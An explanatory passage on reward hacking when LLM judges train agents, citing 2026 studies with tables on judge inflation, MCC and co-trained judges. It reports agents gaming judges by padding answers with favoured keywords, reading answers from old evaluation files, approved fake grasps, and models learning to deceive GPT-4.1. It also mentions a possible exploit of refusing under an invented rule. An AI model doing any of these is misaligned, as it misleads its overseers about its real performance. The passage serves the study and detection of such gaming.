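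*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system in which an optimiser rewrites an agent's prompt to earn higher scores from judges. One judge gave too much weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser made the agent begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. This raised the scores but added nothing of value. In early runs, agents could also read the answers in files containing the results of previous evaluations.

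*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies a similar loop in which agents repeatedly rewrite code to improve its performance. It analyses thousands of trajectories from three leading models and compares a performance measure that takes little compute with results on separate, more realistic tasks. An agent can improve its score on the first measure without improving its results on the realistic tasks, or even while making them worse.

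These loops complicate the usual remedy for reward hacking, which is to restore an earlier copy of the agent. If the agent keeps notes, rereads old outputs or uses a prompt that an optimiser has rewritten, the exploit may be stored in that text, and restoring the old parameters won't remove it.

### Checking the judge as the agent changes

To find out whether a judge is keeping up with its agent, the designer has to compare the judge's verdicts with something more reliable throughout training. *SeekJudge* reports this comparison for an 8-billion-parameter agent trained on desktop tasks for 75 steps. The judge that supplied the reward and the benchmark's checks each gave a verdict on every run. The table shows how much the pass rate rose under each, in percentage points, averaged over three programs.

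| Judge | Rise according to the judge | Rise according to the checks | Unconfirmed rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

CUAJudge's verdicts showed about six times as much improvement as the agent had actually made. OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise, but its agent improved no more than CUAJudge's. OS-Themis was much stricter than the checks, and its pass rate started about 17 percentage points lower, so it may have withheld reward from many real successes. A small unconfirmed rise therefore shows that the agent isn't exploiting the judge much, but not that the judge's rewards train it well.

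Another measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the judge's verdicts with the correct ones:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains a model to play both sides of a debate in front of a weaker judge that never changes. It treats a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) during training as the sign of reward hacking. MCC is 1 for a judge whose approvals and rejections are all correct, and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The judge could solve only about 66% of the problems itself, and the model soon did better than that, so the judge had to check work it often couldn't have done.

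MCC can also fall when the judge's error rates stay the same. For the earlier judge, which approves 90% of successes and 20% of failures, MCC falls from about 0.71 to 0.45 when the agent's success rate rises from 60% to 95%, because failures become rare even among the runs the judge rejects. A designer should therefore track the two error rates separately.

The judges in those debates were fixed. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the model it rewards, starting without training data and updating a challenger, a solver and the judge together. After each round, the researchers measured the judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a fixed set of comparisons between answers.

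| RM-Bench pairs | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97.40% | 96.66% |
| Hard | 85.08% | 89.85% |
| All | 92.61% | 93.95% |

The judge made about a third fewer errors on hard pairs, where the two answers differ only subtly in quality. This is encouraging because a strong solver mostly produces answers that are hard to tell apart. It is also good evidence that joint training doesn't have to make a judge worse.

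But the judge made over a quarter more errors on easy pairs. *J-Zero* attributes this to strong solvers rarely writing obviously bad answers, so the judge gains little from learning to reject them. This could let the solver use an exploit that a person would find obvious, such as a refusal based on an invented rule. RM-Bench also doesn't measure the judge's accuracy on the solver's latest answers, where an exploit would appear. To measure that, someone would have to label a sample of those answers in every round.

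### When a loop corrects errors and when it repeats them

Retraining the judge is meant to extend its training to the agent's latest behaviour. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls this approach evaluator–policy co-evolution. One of its examples is APO, which alternates between training the reward model and the language model as opponents, without new human labels at every step.

The argument against retraining a judge on its own verdicts is that this training provides no way to detect wrong verdicts. The survey warns that the agent and judge may develop a new form of reward hacking that is harder to see.

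A simple calculation shows how both can happen in the same loop. Suppose the system queries the judge three times about each run, takes the majority verdict as the label, and trains the next judge to reproduce those labels exactly. The behaviours come from the earlier example of a robot that should lift a cup.

| Behaviour | Approved at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
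| Real success | 90% | 97% | 99.8% |
| Ordinary failure | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| Fake grasp | 80% | 90% | 97% |

The loop nearly eliminates the random errors, so average accuracy alone would show steady progress. But each round also makes the judge more likely to approve the fake grasp. Adding more rounds or more of the agent's trajectories won't help, because the correct label for the fake grasp has to come from outside the loop, for example from a program that checks the cup's height.

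If people check 200 randomly chosen runs per round, they have an 87% chance of finding an exploit that appears in 1% of runs, but only an 18% chance if it appears in 0.1%. They will therefore tend to find an exploit only after it has begun to spread. Checking the highest-scoring runs first should find it sooner, since exploits that spread earn high rewards.

Work on web agents partly supports training judges on outside labels. The judges in WebRL and SEAgent learned from verdicts confirmed by the benchmarks' checks, and SEAgent's ablation shows how much its agent depended on the judge's training. *OpenWebRL* (2026) describes training a small, 8-billion-parameter judge on 12,500 runs collected during reinforcement learning and labelled by GPT-4.1. The judge learns from the agent's recent behaviour, but it will also learn any mistakes GPT-4.1 makes, and some of Liu and colleagues' chat models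 had learned to deceive GPT-4.1.

*WebGrader* (2026) grades websites that a language model builds. It revises its grading program based on the program's errors, but accepts a change only if it works on separate web pages. The program then stays fixed during reinforcement learning, so the agent can't influence it, but any remaining weakness also stays for the whole run.

Outside labels also have to cover enough cases. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the researchers adjusted a judge's prompt until the judge agreed with human labels on 80% of 15 code directories. With the same prompt, it agreed on only 51.9% of the full set of 54 repositories. If the full set included the original 15 with the same results, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%. Testing the adjusted judge on a few labelled cases held out from the adjustment would have exposed the problem before any agent trained on its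 scores.
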